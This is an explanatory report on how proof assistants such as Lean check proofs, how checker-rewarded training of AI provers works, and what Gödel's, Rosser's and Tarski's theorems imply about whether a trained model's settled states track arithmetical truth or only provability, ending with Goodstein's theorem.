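# Incompleteness, proof assistants and mathematical truth: what a model rewarded for checked proofs can mean

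## Proof checkers, checker rewards and the question of what a trained model means

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. People, and now AI systems, write the statements and proofs for it in an exact symbolic language. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples, but most AI research with proof assistants uses Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. AI developers now also use Lean to train language models. Each time Lean accepts a proof that the model wrote, the model receives a reward, which is a number that the training procedure pushes the model to increase.

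Rewarding a model for proofs that Lean accepts raises a question in the philosophy of mathematics, because having a proof in Lean is different from being true. If a model comes out of this training confident in a theorem about whole numbers, its confidence may be about whole numbers or only about what Lean can prove.

### Formal systems and what Lean checks

A formal system is a language together with axioms (sentences to start from) and rules for getting further sentences out of them, all so exact that a computer can check whether a given derivation follows them. A very small one deals only with addition and writes numbers as strokes. Its single axiom says that one and one make two. It has two rules. Given a line already derived, one may add a stroke to the first group and a stroke to the last, or add a stroke to the second group and a stroke to the last. Four lines then derive that 2 plus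 3 is 5:

```
|  + |   = ||       axiom
|| + |   = |||      first rule
|| + ||  = ||||     second rule
|| + ||| = |||||    second rule
```

A sentence is provable in a system if some finite derivation ends with it, whether or not anybody ever finds it. Somebody who had never heard of addition could check the four lines above, because the rules concern only the marks. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, quote a 1933 lecture in which the logician Kurt Gödel said that formal rules depend only on "the outward structure of the formulas", not on their meaning, so even a machine could apply them. In the stroke system, we can also tell in advance which sentences have derivations by counting the strokes. In systems strong enough for serious mathematics, there is no such easy test, and finding a derivation can take centuries, although checking a finished one is still mechanical.

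Lean's own system is of the strong sort. The home page of Lean has a short theorem about factorials (n!, the product of the numbers from 1 to n, with 0! set at 1), which fits on three lines:

```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
  intro n
  induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The *statement* is the part between the colon and the sign `:=`. It means that for every natural number n, n! is greater than 0. Everything after `:= by` is the *proof*, written as commands that Lean users call tactics. The first, `intro n`, takes an arbitrary number n. Then `induction n` splits the problem into two cases, the number 0 and the step from any number to the next. Finally, `grind`, an automatic procedure, proves both cases using the definition of the factorial. The first case holds because 0! is 1. The second holds because (n+1)! is n+1 times n!, and both factors are positive.

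Tactics are only a convenient way of building a single object, the proof term. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks whether that term proves the statement. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on turning research mathematics into Lean code, states the principle that theorems are types and proofs are terms of those types. A type is a kind of data, as "whole number" is the type of 7. Lean treats statements as types too, so the statement about factorials is a type and any proof of it is a term of that type. Checking a proof is then much like checking that a program never uses a word where a number is required.

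Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), illustrates the kernel in *Lean* with a deliberately incorrect proof that 3 is odd. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some k, and the proof offers k = 2. Lean rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Since 3 is in fact odd, the rejection shows only that this proof fails, not that the statement is false.

The opposite error also occurs, where the statement itself is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, has two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles this as a well-formed statement, but it is false and has no correct proof, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A reader in a hurry might never notice that it differs from what Fermat wrote.

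In this report, a proof is *accepted* if a particular checking program passed it on a particular run. Acceptance is excellent evidence that the statement is provable, but programs have faults. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that their interface to Lean had let through invalid proofs, so they exported every proof their system found and checked it again separately.

### Truth, consistency and soundness

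An arithmetic sentence is *true* if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. This definition doesn't involve axioms or derivations. The sentence about factorials would be true even if nobody had invented Lean, because 0!, 1!, 2! and all the rest are greater than 0.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is *sound* for arithmetic if every arithmetic sentence it proves is true. The stroke system is sound because its axiom is a true equation and both rules lead from true equations only to true ones. If we add a second axiom, | + | = |||, the system proves infinitely many falsehoods, but it is still consistent because its language has no negation. Any sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can be unsound. Gödel's incompleteness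 theorems supply examples of such systems that have the usual logic, including negation.

Arithmetic sentences also differ in form, and two forms matter here. A *Σ1 sentence* (read "sigma-one") says that some number passes a mechanical test, one that a computer can always finish. An example is "Some number greater than 1 is both a square and a cube", which is true because 64 is both. A *Π1 sentence* ("pi-one") says that every number passes such a test. The theorem about factorials is a Π1 sentence, because for any given n a computer can work out n! and check whether it exceeds 0. Fermat's Last Theorem is another, once its four numbers are encoded as a single number, which is easy to do.

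A search through the numbers will eventually confirm any true Σ1 sentence, because it only has to reach one number that passes. One failing number refutes a Π1 sentence, but checking numbers one at a time can never establish it. That takes a proof or some other reason to believe the sentence.

### How rewards from a checker train a model

The false version of Fermat's theorem shows how the training works. A program picks the statement from a large collection and gives it to the model. The model tries to prove it or disprove it, which in Lean means proving its negation, and Lean checks the attempt. Every attempt to prove the statement fails, but sooner or later the model may try to prove the negation using a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, and the kernel accepts that proof. The training program also has to reject attempts that contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof that has yet to be supplied.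 In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the steps in the successful proof become more likely in similar situations. The cycle repeats with other statements, often millions of times.

This is a *checker reward*, which the training program gives only when a proof checker accepts the model's output. No person judges whether the proof is illuminating or the theorem worth having. The reward reflects facts about the natural numbers only in so far as Lean's axioms and rules describe them correctly.

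The best-known case is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in Hubert, Mehta and colleagues' *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its design is still a good guide, although its results are now old. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a language model joined to AlphaZero, the learning method that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. A second model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing about 80 million formal statements. Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also gives the 80 million figure.

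Many of those translations were inexact, but this hardly mattered. Chen and Jiang (2026) explain in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the model can try to prove or disprove. The model therefore practises on the formal statement, whether or not it matches anything a mathematician has asked.

In Chen and Jiang's account, AlphaProof treats a proof as a sequence of moves. The position is the list of open goals, each with its available assumptions. A move is a tactic, and Lean computes the resulting position. One part of the network proposes tactics, and another estimates how far the current position is from a finished proof. The system loses a point for each step, and when a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts, so training favours short proofs. A scheduling program picks statements that the system has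 not yet solved or solves only sometimes. Kripner and Straka built an open system with the same design, using a reward equal to minus the depth of the finished proof. They kept mixing in human-written proofs throughout training to keep it stable.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on them until it could solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. A companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sittings of four and a half hours.

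Provers in 2026 are far ahead of that. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (July 2026) announces a freely available model that tries to prove or disprove a given statement, revising its attempt in response to Lean's error messages until it succeeds or reaches a set limit. It solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, at about $4 a problem. The model solved only 44 problems when allowed 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and reached 587 when allowed four million. Provers are no longer limited to competition problems either. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete Lean proof of the theorem, written by the company's model Claude in 11 days and some 13 million lines.

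Hardly any of these models learned from the checker alone. AlphaProof's network first learned to predict hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Kripner and Straka also began with general mathematical writing, because a model that cannot yet produce a sensible tactic would get almost no reward. The prover in *OProver* (2026) trained on a further 65 billion tokens before its reinforcement learning, of which about 30% related to Lean and 40% was other mathematical material. So before its first reward, a model has usually trained on many sentences by people who were writing about numbers and who used "true" and "provable" to mean different things.

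### What a settled state could mean

Suppose the training has gone well and the model settles on some sentence φ. It uses φ as a step in later proofs, answers yes when asked whether φ, and does not test it further. Some internal state of the model causes this behaviour. The *content* of a state is what it represents to be the case, and philosophers commonly specify content by the condition under which the state is true. For example, the belief that there is milk in the fridge is true if there is milk in the fridge. Seeing a white carton may have caused the belief, but the belief is about milk and would be false if the carton were empty.

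The model's state about φ could mean φ itself (the *truth reading*) or that φ is provable in Lean's system (the *provability reading*). The theorem about factorials illustrates the difference. The theorem is a Π1 sentence about every natural number, while the claim that it is provable is about the existence of a single finite derivation. Because derivations can be numbered and checked mechanically, that claim amounts to a Σ1 sentence.

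The rewards do not obviously favour either the truth reading or the provability reading. If Lean's system is sound, every sentence it proves is true, so every properly earned reward is for a sentence that is both true and provable. If the system is consistent, Gödel's theorems imply that some truths have no derivation in it, and a correctly working checker gives no reward for those. According to success semantics, a theory that ties the content of a belief to whatever makes actions based on it succeed, this seems to be a reason to favour the provability reading.

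A child who learns multiplication from a teacher with an answer key is in a somewhat similar position to a prover rewarded by a checker. The child gets a tick for 7 × 8 = 56, and most people would say the child comes to believe that seven eights are 56, rather than that the key has 56 in that place. But the child also counts coins and shares out sweets, while a prover may have only the checker to learn from, though it has already been trained on a large body of text. The answer may also differ between parts of the network. The part of AlphaProof that estimates the distance to a finished proof is hard to interpret as being about anything other than proofs, but estimating that distance is different from having a settled view on φ.

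The answer decides whether such states count as mathematical beliefs. A programmer who relies on a theorem that a certain loop stops on every input wants to know about the loop. If the model's state means only that Lean can prove the theorem, the programmer can draw a conclusion about the loop only by also assuming that what Lean proves is true. If Lean's system were unsound, the state could be correct while the loop ran forever. The provability reading also changes what counts as disagreement. If a mathematician holds that φ is true and a model concludes that φ has no derivation in Lean, they could both be right on that reading.

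## Gödel's theorems applied to Lean, step by step

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, implies that if Lean is consistent, some true statements cannot be proved in it. The proof shows how to use the axioms and rules of a formal system to construct a particular sentence about the natural numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

### The arithmetic sentences that Lean proves

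The theorem concerns the language of arithmetic, which has symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication, equality and "less than", variables for natural numbers, and logical words such as "not", "if", "every" and "some". Lean's language is much larger and can easily express arithmetic. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) translate an arithmetic sentence by letting its variables range over `Nat`, Lean's type of natural numbers, and remark that this takes little more than copying the sentence.

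Let T be the set of arithmetic sentences whose translations Lean proves. Gödel's argument needs two facts about T. First, a program can list its members. The program goes through all finite texts in order and checks whether each is a complete derivation by Lean's rules. If it is, and its conclusion translates an arithmetic sentence, the program prints that sentence. The program runs forever and eventually prints every member of T, but someone waiting for a particular sentence may never learn whether it will appear.

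Second, T includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. They consist of basic laws of addition and multiplication together with induction, the principle behind the tactic `induction n` in the proof about factorials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a system need only contain a translation of basic arithmetic, so the theorem also covers set theory. A chapter of University of Nottingham lecture notes, *Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, applies the argument directly to Lean, starting from a Lean type whose members are formulas.

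Considering only arithmetic sentences also excludes some statements that Lean can neither prove nor refute for less interesting reasons. Sudhir (2020), in *How does Godel manifest in Type theory?*, asked other Lean users about one example, ℕ = ℤ, which states that the natural numbers and the integers are the same type. Mario Carneiro, whose description of Lean's type theory Bresolin and Mamino build on, replied that this was "much more boring" than Gödel's kind of incompleteness. Kevin Buzzard pointed out that the statement would be provable if Lean's library had defined the integers as the natural numbers with a different zero, addition and multiplication. Its status therefore depends on a programmer's choice of definition, not on any fact about numbers.

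### Derivations as numbers

Computers store every text as a number. In the ASCII encoding, the characters of `0=0` have the numbers 48, 61 and 48. Writing them as three-digit blocks gives 048061048, so 48,061,048 can serve as the code of that sentence. A derivation is a longer text with a larger code. Any scheme works as long as a computer can convert text to code and back.

A computer can test, for any given x and y, whether x is the code of a derivation of the sentence with code y. Gödel showed how to express tests of this kind using only addition, multiplication and logic. Prf(x, y) is the formula for this test. The provability formula Prov(y) is "some number x satisfies Prf(x, y)", which makes it a Σ1 claim. Prov(φ) is short for Prov applied to the code of φ. The signs ¬, → and ↔ mean "not", "if … then" and "if and only if".

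T is strong enough to prove the result of any mechanical test on particular numbers. So if T proves φ, some actual number n codes the derivation, T proves that n does so, and T therefore proves Prov(φ). This is D1, the first of three *derivability conditions*.

### A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability

The next step is the *diagonal lemma*. For any arithmetic formula A(x) with one variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(D), where A(D) again means A applied to the code of D.

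To construct D, let s(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the number n for the variable in the formula with code n. A computer can calculate s(n). Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of s(x)", and let b be its code. Let D be the sentence B(b), which is "A holds of s(b)". Since B is the formula with code b, s(b) is the code of B(b), which is D. So D is true exactly when A holds of D's code. T can prove this equivalence because the proof only requires calculating s(b).

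The philosopher W. V. Quine devised an English version of the trick. Adapted to provability, it reads: "is unprovable when it follows its own quotation" is unprovable when it follows its own quotation. The sentence describes how to build a sentence, and following the description produces the same sentence, so it refers to itself without using the words "this sentence".

Applying the lemma to ¬Prov(x) produces the *Gödel sentence* G, for which T proves

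```
G ↔ ¬Prov(G)
```

Suppose T proves G. By D1, T also proves Prov(G). But T proves that G is equivalent to ¬Prov(G), so it proves ¬Prov(G). T is then inconsistent, because it proves both Prov(G) and ¬Prov(G). Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then, by the equivalence, it proves Prov(G), the claim that some number codes a derivation of G. If T is consistent, there is no such number, because T cannot prove both G and ¬G. So T has proved a false Σ1 sentence, which is a serious fault but not a contradiction. T could consistently prove of each particular number that it does not code a derivation of G, and still prove that some number does. To rule this out, we must assume that T is *Σ1-sound*, that is, it proves no false Σ1 sentences. Then T proves neither G nor ¬G, so G is independent of T.

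The diagonal lemma guarantees only that G and ¬Prov(G) have the same truth value, not that they are synonymous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against taking literally the claim, common in popular accounts, that G "says of itself" that it is unprovable. This matters for questions about what a model's states mean, because two sentences can be provably equivalent and still differ in content.

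### What the first theorem assumes, and what Rosser removed

The theorem just proved assumes that a program can list what T proves, that T contains a certain amount of arithmetic, and that T is Σ1-sound. Instead of Σ1-soundness, Gödel's own paper used a somewhat stronger condition called ω-consistency, which he could define without mentioning truth. Many of the philosophers around him in Vienna were suspicious of the notion of truth.

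Very little arithmetic is needed. Robinson arithmetic (Q), which has seven axioms and no induction, is enough. Multiplication is essential, though. The stroke system deals only with addition, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that even the full theory of addition, with "every" and "some", is complete.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser weakened the theorem's assumption from Σ1-soundness to consistency. He changed the provability formula to Prov*(φ), which means that some number codes a derivation of φ and no smaller number codes a derivation of ¬φ. If T is consistent, Prov and Prov* hold of the same sentences. The diagonal lemma applied to ¬Prov* gives a sentence R equivalent to "for every derivation of R, there is a derivation of ¬R with a smaller code".

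Suppose a consistent T proves R, by a derivation with code n. Since T is consistent, no number codes a derivation of ¬R, and T can confirm this for each of the finitely many numbers below n. So T proves Prov*(R), and hence ¬R, which contradicts its consistency. Suppose instead that T proves ¬R, by a derivation with code m. T can confirm that no number up to m codes a derivation of R, so it proves that any derivation of R would have a code larger than m. From this T proves R, which is again a contradiction. The MIT lecture notes *First Incompleteness Theorem* state the result for any consistent set of axioms that includes Q and that a program can list.

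### Why G is true if Lean is consistent

G is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a derivation of G. If T is consistent, then T does not prove G, so no number codes such a derivation and G is true. We can rely on this equivalence because it follows from an elementary calculation with codes and does not depend on Lean's more powerful axioms.

G is therefore "true but unprovable" only if Lean is consistent. If Lean were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including G, and G would be false. So the argument establishes "if Lean is consistent, then G is true", and anyone who wants to assert G outright needs a reason to think that Lean is consistent.

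"Unprovable" here means unprovable in T. We can always add G to T as a new axiom, and the enlarged system then proves G in one line, although it has a Gödel sentence of its own. The logician Rachael Alvir makes this point in Wolchover's essay *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, noting that Gödel wrote in a 1931 footnote that his sentences were undecidable only relative to one system.

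Suppose a training program included G among the statements to prove or disprove. If Lean is Σ1-sound, no attempt in either direction could properly earn a reward, however capable the model became. We could not tell G from a theorem that is still too hard for the model by looking at the reward signal alone.

### The second theorem

Let Con(T) be the sentence ¬Prov(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, Con(T) is true exactly when T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T that contains enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T).

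The idea is to carry out the first half of the earlier proof inside T. That half showed that if T is consistent, then G has no derivation. If T can prove this conditional, it proves Con(T) → G, and then it cannot prove Con(T), because it would get G as well. Formalising the argument takes two further derivability conditions in addition to D1. The logician Martin Löb gave the list its now standard form in 1955, though books number the last two differently:

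- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
- D2: T proves Prov(φ → ψ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(ψ)).
- D3: T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

D2 means that T can prove that derivations combine in the obvious way: from a derivation of φ → ψ and a derivation of φ, one gets a derivation of ψ. D3 is D1 as a theorem of T itself. With all three, T can derive the following lines:

```
1.  G → ¬Prov(G)                  diagonal lemma
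2.  Prov(G) → Prov(¬Prov(G))      from 1, by D1 and D2
3.  Prov(G) → Prov(Prov(G))       D3
4.  Prov(G) → Prov(0 = 1)         from 2 and 3, by D1 and D2
5.  Con(T) → ¬Prov(G)             from 4
6.  Con(T) → G                    from 5, by the diagonal lemma
```

Line 4 holds because anyone with derivations of both Prov(G) and ¬Prov(G) can derive anything at all, including 0 = 1.

The second theorem is more delicate than the first because it depends on how we express consistency. Suppose we use Rosser's formula and define consistency as ¬Prov*(0 = 1). A consistent T proves this easily, because it has a derivation of 0 ≠ 1, with some code k, and can prove that no number below k codes a derivation of 0 = 1. This doesn't show that T is consistent, because ¬Prov*(0 = 1) would still hold if a derivation of 0 = 1 had a code larger than k. So although Prov and Prov* hold of the same sentences if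 T is consistent, T can prove different things about them.

The theorem does not prevent people from knowing that Lean is consistent. A proof of Con(T) within T would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent T would also prove Con(T). Carneiro has proved Lean's consistency outside T, using strong axioms of set theory, and anyone who accepts those axioms has good reason to accept Con(T).

### Where truth and provability separate

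T proves every true Σ1 sentence. Logicians call this property *Σ1-completeness*, and even Q has it. If some number passes a mechanical test, the steps of the test on that number can be written out as a proof in T that it passes, and it follows in T that some number does. For example, "Some number greater than 1 is both a square and a cube" can be proved this way by checking 64.

Π1 sentences behave differently. A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, and T can check the counterexample and refute the sentence. It follows that a Π1 sentence that T does not refute must be true, and in particular that every *independent* Π1 sentence is true. It also follows that a consistent T proves no false Π1 sentences, because it would refute them too. For a consistent T, the possibilities are:

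| | T proves it | T refutes it | Independent of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 sentence | true if T is Σ1-sound | false | false |
| Π1 sentence | true | false if T is Σ1-sound | true |

So Π1 sentences are the simplest sentences that can be true but unprovable in Lean. G is an example, since it is equivalent to the Π1 claim that no number codes a derivation of G. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is also Π1. A proof that it is independent of Lean would therefore prove it true. The twin prime conjecture, which Bresolin and Mamino use as their example, has a more complicated form. It says that for every a there is a b such that a + b and a + b + 2 are both prime. No mechanical test of a single number could refute it, so we could not tell from its independence alone whether it was true.

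These unprovable truths can be about ordinary polynomial equations. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that every Σ1 claim is equivalent to the claim that some polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. So if Lean is Σ1-sound, there is a polynomial equation that has no whole-number solutions, but Lean cannot prove that it has none. It would be the same general type of equation as x² + y² = 3, which also has no whole-number solutions, but much longer.

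The claim that a particular run of a computer program will eventually stop is Σ1, so Lean can prove it if it is true. If Lean is Σ1-sound, the truth reading and the provability reading therefore always agree on whether a model's state about this claim is correct. The claim that a run will go on forever is Π1, and it can be true without having a proof in Lean. On the provability reading, a model's state about that claim can therefore be false even though the program does run forever.

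### A consistent system that proves a falsehood

Two entries in the table require Σ1-soundness, which a consistent system can lack. For an example, let U be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the axiom ¬Con(ZFC), which means that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC.

If ZFC is consistent, so is U. If U were inconsistent, ZFC would refute the new axiom and so prove Con(ZFC), which is impossible by the second theorem. The new axiom is also false if ZFC is consistent, so U is then a consistent system that proves a false Σ1 sentence. The proof takes one line because the sentence is an axiom of U.

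U can be consistent despite this axiom because its axioms hold in a structure whose "natural numbers" include extra elements that come after all the ordinary ones. One of these extra elements serves as the code of a contradiction. Bresolin and Mamino point out that Lean can build such a structure, in which ¬Con(ZFC) holds, although the same sentence is false for Lean's own `Nat`. They also observe that U is consistent if and only if ZFC is, but that a proof in U would hardly persuade anyone that its conclusion was true.

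U also shows why Gödel had to assume more than consistency. U proves that ZFC is inconsistent, and since U contains ZFC, it also proves ¬Con(U). From this, U can derive the negation of its own Gödel sentence, so the Gödel sentence is not independent of U, even though it is true. Rosser's sentence is independent of U.

A model trained with a checker for U in place of Lean would earn a reward for "proving" that ZFC is inconsistent. Its resulting state would be correct if it means only that U proves this, but false if it means that ZFC is inconsistent. Unlike G, which was a truth that earned no reward, this is a falsehood that earns one, and no contradiction will ever reveal this, because U is consistent. So the consistency of a checker's system doesn't guarantee that its rewards go to truths, except for Π1 sentences.

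### Truth has no definition in arithmetic

Although the arithmetic formula Prov expresses provability, Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetic formula holds of the codes of all true arithmetic sentences and no others. Suppose a formula True(x) did. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence L that is true if and only if ¬True(L). But True(L) would hold exactly when L is true, so L would be true if and only if it was not true.

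Gödel found this result before the incompleteness theorems. In 1930 he was trying to prove the consistency of a theory of the real numbers, and his attempt required a definition of arithmetical truth. The result also gives a short proof of incompleteness. The set of sentences T proves can be defined in arithmetic but the set of true sentences can't, so the two sets differ. If T proves only true sentences, there must therefore be true sentences it doesn't prove. One advantage of constructing G is that it identifies such a sentence, which this argument doesn't do.

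Provability in any other formal system also has an arithmetic definition, so by Tarski's theorem it cannot coincide with arithmetical truth either. Provability can still coincide with truth for a restricted class of sentences. If T is Σ1-sound, for example, Prov holds of a Σ1 sentence exactly when the sentence is true.

Richer languages can define arithmetical truth in full. Lean's language is one of them, because it can express statements about sets of numbers and functions on sentences. Defining truth for all of Lean's own sentences would require a still richer language.

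### The theorems as Lean proofs

Because Lean can define arithmetical truth, it can also prove theorems about how truth differs from provability. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, September 2026) describes Lean proofs of both incompleteness theorems. People wrote the main proofs without AI, and both were complete, with no `sorry` left, on 4 September 2024.

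Computer-checked proofs of the first theorem go back to Natarajan Shankar's work in 1986. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes Lawrence Paulson's proof in Isabelle, which was the first to include the second theorem. The two proofs together take fewer than 12,400 lines. Paulson coded sentences as finite sets, whereas Saitou and Noguchi use numbers throughout. As far as they know, theirs is the first full version carried out entirely within arithmetic.

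Their main difficulty was the second theorem, because it requires showing that T can prove facts about its own derivations. Writing those derivations out would have meant working in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean, so they reasoned about an arbitrary structure that satisfies the axioms and used the fact that whatever holds in every such structure is provable from them.

| Theorem | What they assume about T | Conclusion |
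|---|---|---|
| First theorem | Σ1-sound and contains R₀ | some sentence is independent of T |
| Rosser's version | consistent and contains IΣ1 | some sentence is independent of T |
| Truth and provability differ | consistent and contains IΣ1 | some true sentence is unprovable in T |
| Second theorem | consistent and contains IΣ1 | T does not prove Con(T) |
| Tarski's theorem | no assumption about T | no arithmetic formula defines truth |

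R₀ is weaker than Q. Apart from the rules for equality, it contains only the sums and products of particular numbers, the statement m ≠ n for each pair of different numbers m and n, and, for each n, a list of the numbers below n. IΣ1, which PA includes, consists of basic laws of arithmetic and induction for Σ1 formulas. A computer must also be able to recognise T's axioms, although Saitou and Noguchi show that for the second and third theorems in the table, a program need only list them.

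The third theorem is the most relevant to checker rewards. In slightly simplified notation, its conclusion in Lean is

```
∃ δ : ArithmeticSentence, (ℕ ⊨ δ) ∧ (T ⊬ δ)
```

which means that there is an arithmetic sentence δ that is true of the natural numbers and that T does not prove. Saitou and Noguchi also prove in Lean that PA is Σ1-sound and hence consistent. So Lean proves, with no further assumption, that PA misses some truths.

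When T is the set of arithmetic sentences that Lean itself proves, Lean cannot drop the assumption that T is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence is missing from T would prove that T is consistent. By the second theorem, Lean cannot do that unless it is inconsistent. It can at most prove that if T is consistent, then some true arithmetic sentence is missing from T.

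A prover could earn a reward for any of these theorems, so it can be rewarded for proving that truth and provability in PA differ. This doesn't refute the provability reading, because a defender can apply that reading to the new theorem too and hold that the model's state means only that Lean proves that the two differ.

Saitou and Noguchi also formalise a variant of G about the length of proofs. Choose a very large number N, and use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence equivalent to "no number below N codes a derivation of this sentence". If there were such a derivation, T would prove the sentence and could also check that it was false, so T would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. T can prove it by checking the numbers below N one at a time, but every derivation has a code of at least N. Their N depends on a number e, and is 16 when e is 2 and 2²⁵⁶ when e is 3. They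 note that when e is a billion, nobody could ever write down or read a proof. No checker could ever run on one either, so some truths are provable in Lean even though no model will ever earn a reward by proving them there.

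## Arithmetic statements that Lean can and cannot settle

Gödel sentences are artificial, because logicians construct each one to be unprovable in a given system. Some more natural arithmetic statements are also unprovable in particular systems, and logicians compare them by the strength of the axioms needed to prove them. Lean is strong enough to prove many statements that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot, and some that the set theory ZFC cannot.

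### Universes and inaccessible cardinals

Benjamin Werner in 1997 and Mario Carneiro in 2019 proved the two halves of the result that Lean's theory is consistent if and only if ZFC∞ is. ZFC∞ is ZFC plus, for each number n, an axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size κ such that any set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and combining fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, gives a set that is still smaller than κ. If such a κ exists, the sets that appear before stage κ in the step-by-step construction of all sets satisfy every axiom of ZFC. So ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves Con(ZFC), which ZFC alone cannot do if it is consistent.

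Lean gets the same strength from its *universes*, which are types whose members are types, rather than from an axiom about cardinals. The number 7 has the type `Nat`, `Nat` has the type `Type 0`, `Type 0` has the type `Type 1`, and so on. To model ZFC in Lean, one treats a set as a tree in which each branch leads to the tree of one member, so the empty set is a tree with no branches. If the branches at every point form a type in `Type 0`, then the type of all such trees is in `Type 1`, and Lean proves that these trees satisfy the axioms of ZFC. Higher universes supply inaccessible cardinals. According to *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026), n + 2 universes are enough for ZFC with n inaccessibles.

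Any single proof uses only finitely many universes, which limits what it can establish. In *Theory of Lean with n universes* (2024), a discussion started by Jason Rute, Carneiro explained that Lean with 8 universes cannot prove the consistency of ZFC with more than 8 inaccessibles, because ZFC with 8 inaccessibles proves that Lean with 8 universes is consistent. Lean 4, the current version, has added rules that Carneiro's 2019 proof did not cover. Carneiro warns in *Lean4Lean* that the proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

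Carneiro's September 2026 paper shows that a small part of Lean is enough to go beyond ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The difficult axiom is Replacement. If a rule assigns exactly one object to each member of a set, Replacement guarantees that those objects form a set. Building that set as a tree in Lean requires a function that produces the objects, and a proof that each object exists doesn't provide one. The axiom of choice does, so logicians had expected Lean without choice to be much weaker than ZF.

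Carneiro used only the type of statements, `Type 0` and `Type 1`, with no axioms. He assumed only excluded middle, the principle that every statement or its negation holds, which Lean normally derives from choice. He found a recursion that computes the missing objects, unless it gets stuck at some stage in the construction of sets. In that case, the sets before that stage already form a model of ZF. Either way ZF has a model, so it is consistent. Anthropic's Claude proposed several of the constructions, including the recursion, and wrote most of the 2,000 lines of Lean. Gödel had shown that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so this small part of Lean also proves Con(ZFC).

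### Goodstein's theorem

Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein published in 1944, needs far less than ZFC but more than PA. Take any number and write it in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. Replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue. The theorem is that the sequence always reaches 0. From 3, it does so quickly:

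| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By base 4 the number is smaller than the base, so changing the base has no effect and the sequence counts down. The sequence from 4 grows at first. Since 4 is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1, or 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

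The last column of the table shows why. *Ordinals* continue the natural numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the natural numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Replacing the base by ω turns each number in the sequence into an ordinal. Changing the base from 2 to 3 doesn't change the ordinal, because ω stands for the base in both cases, and subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. So the ordinals fall at every step, even while the numbers rise. Ordinals cannot fall forever. For example, any step down from ω lands on a natural number, from which only finitely many steps remain. The sequence must therefore reach 0.

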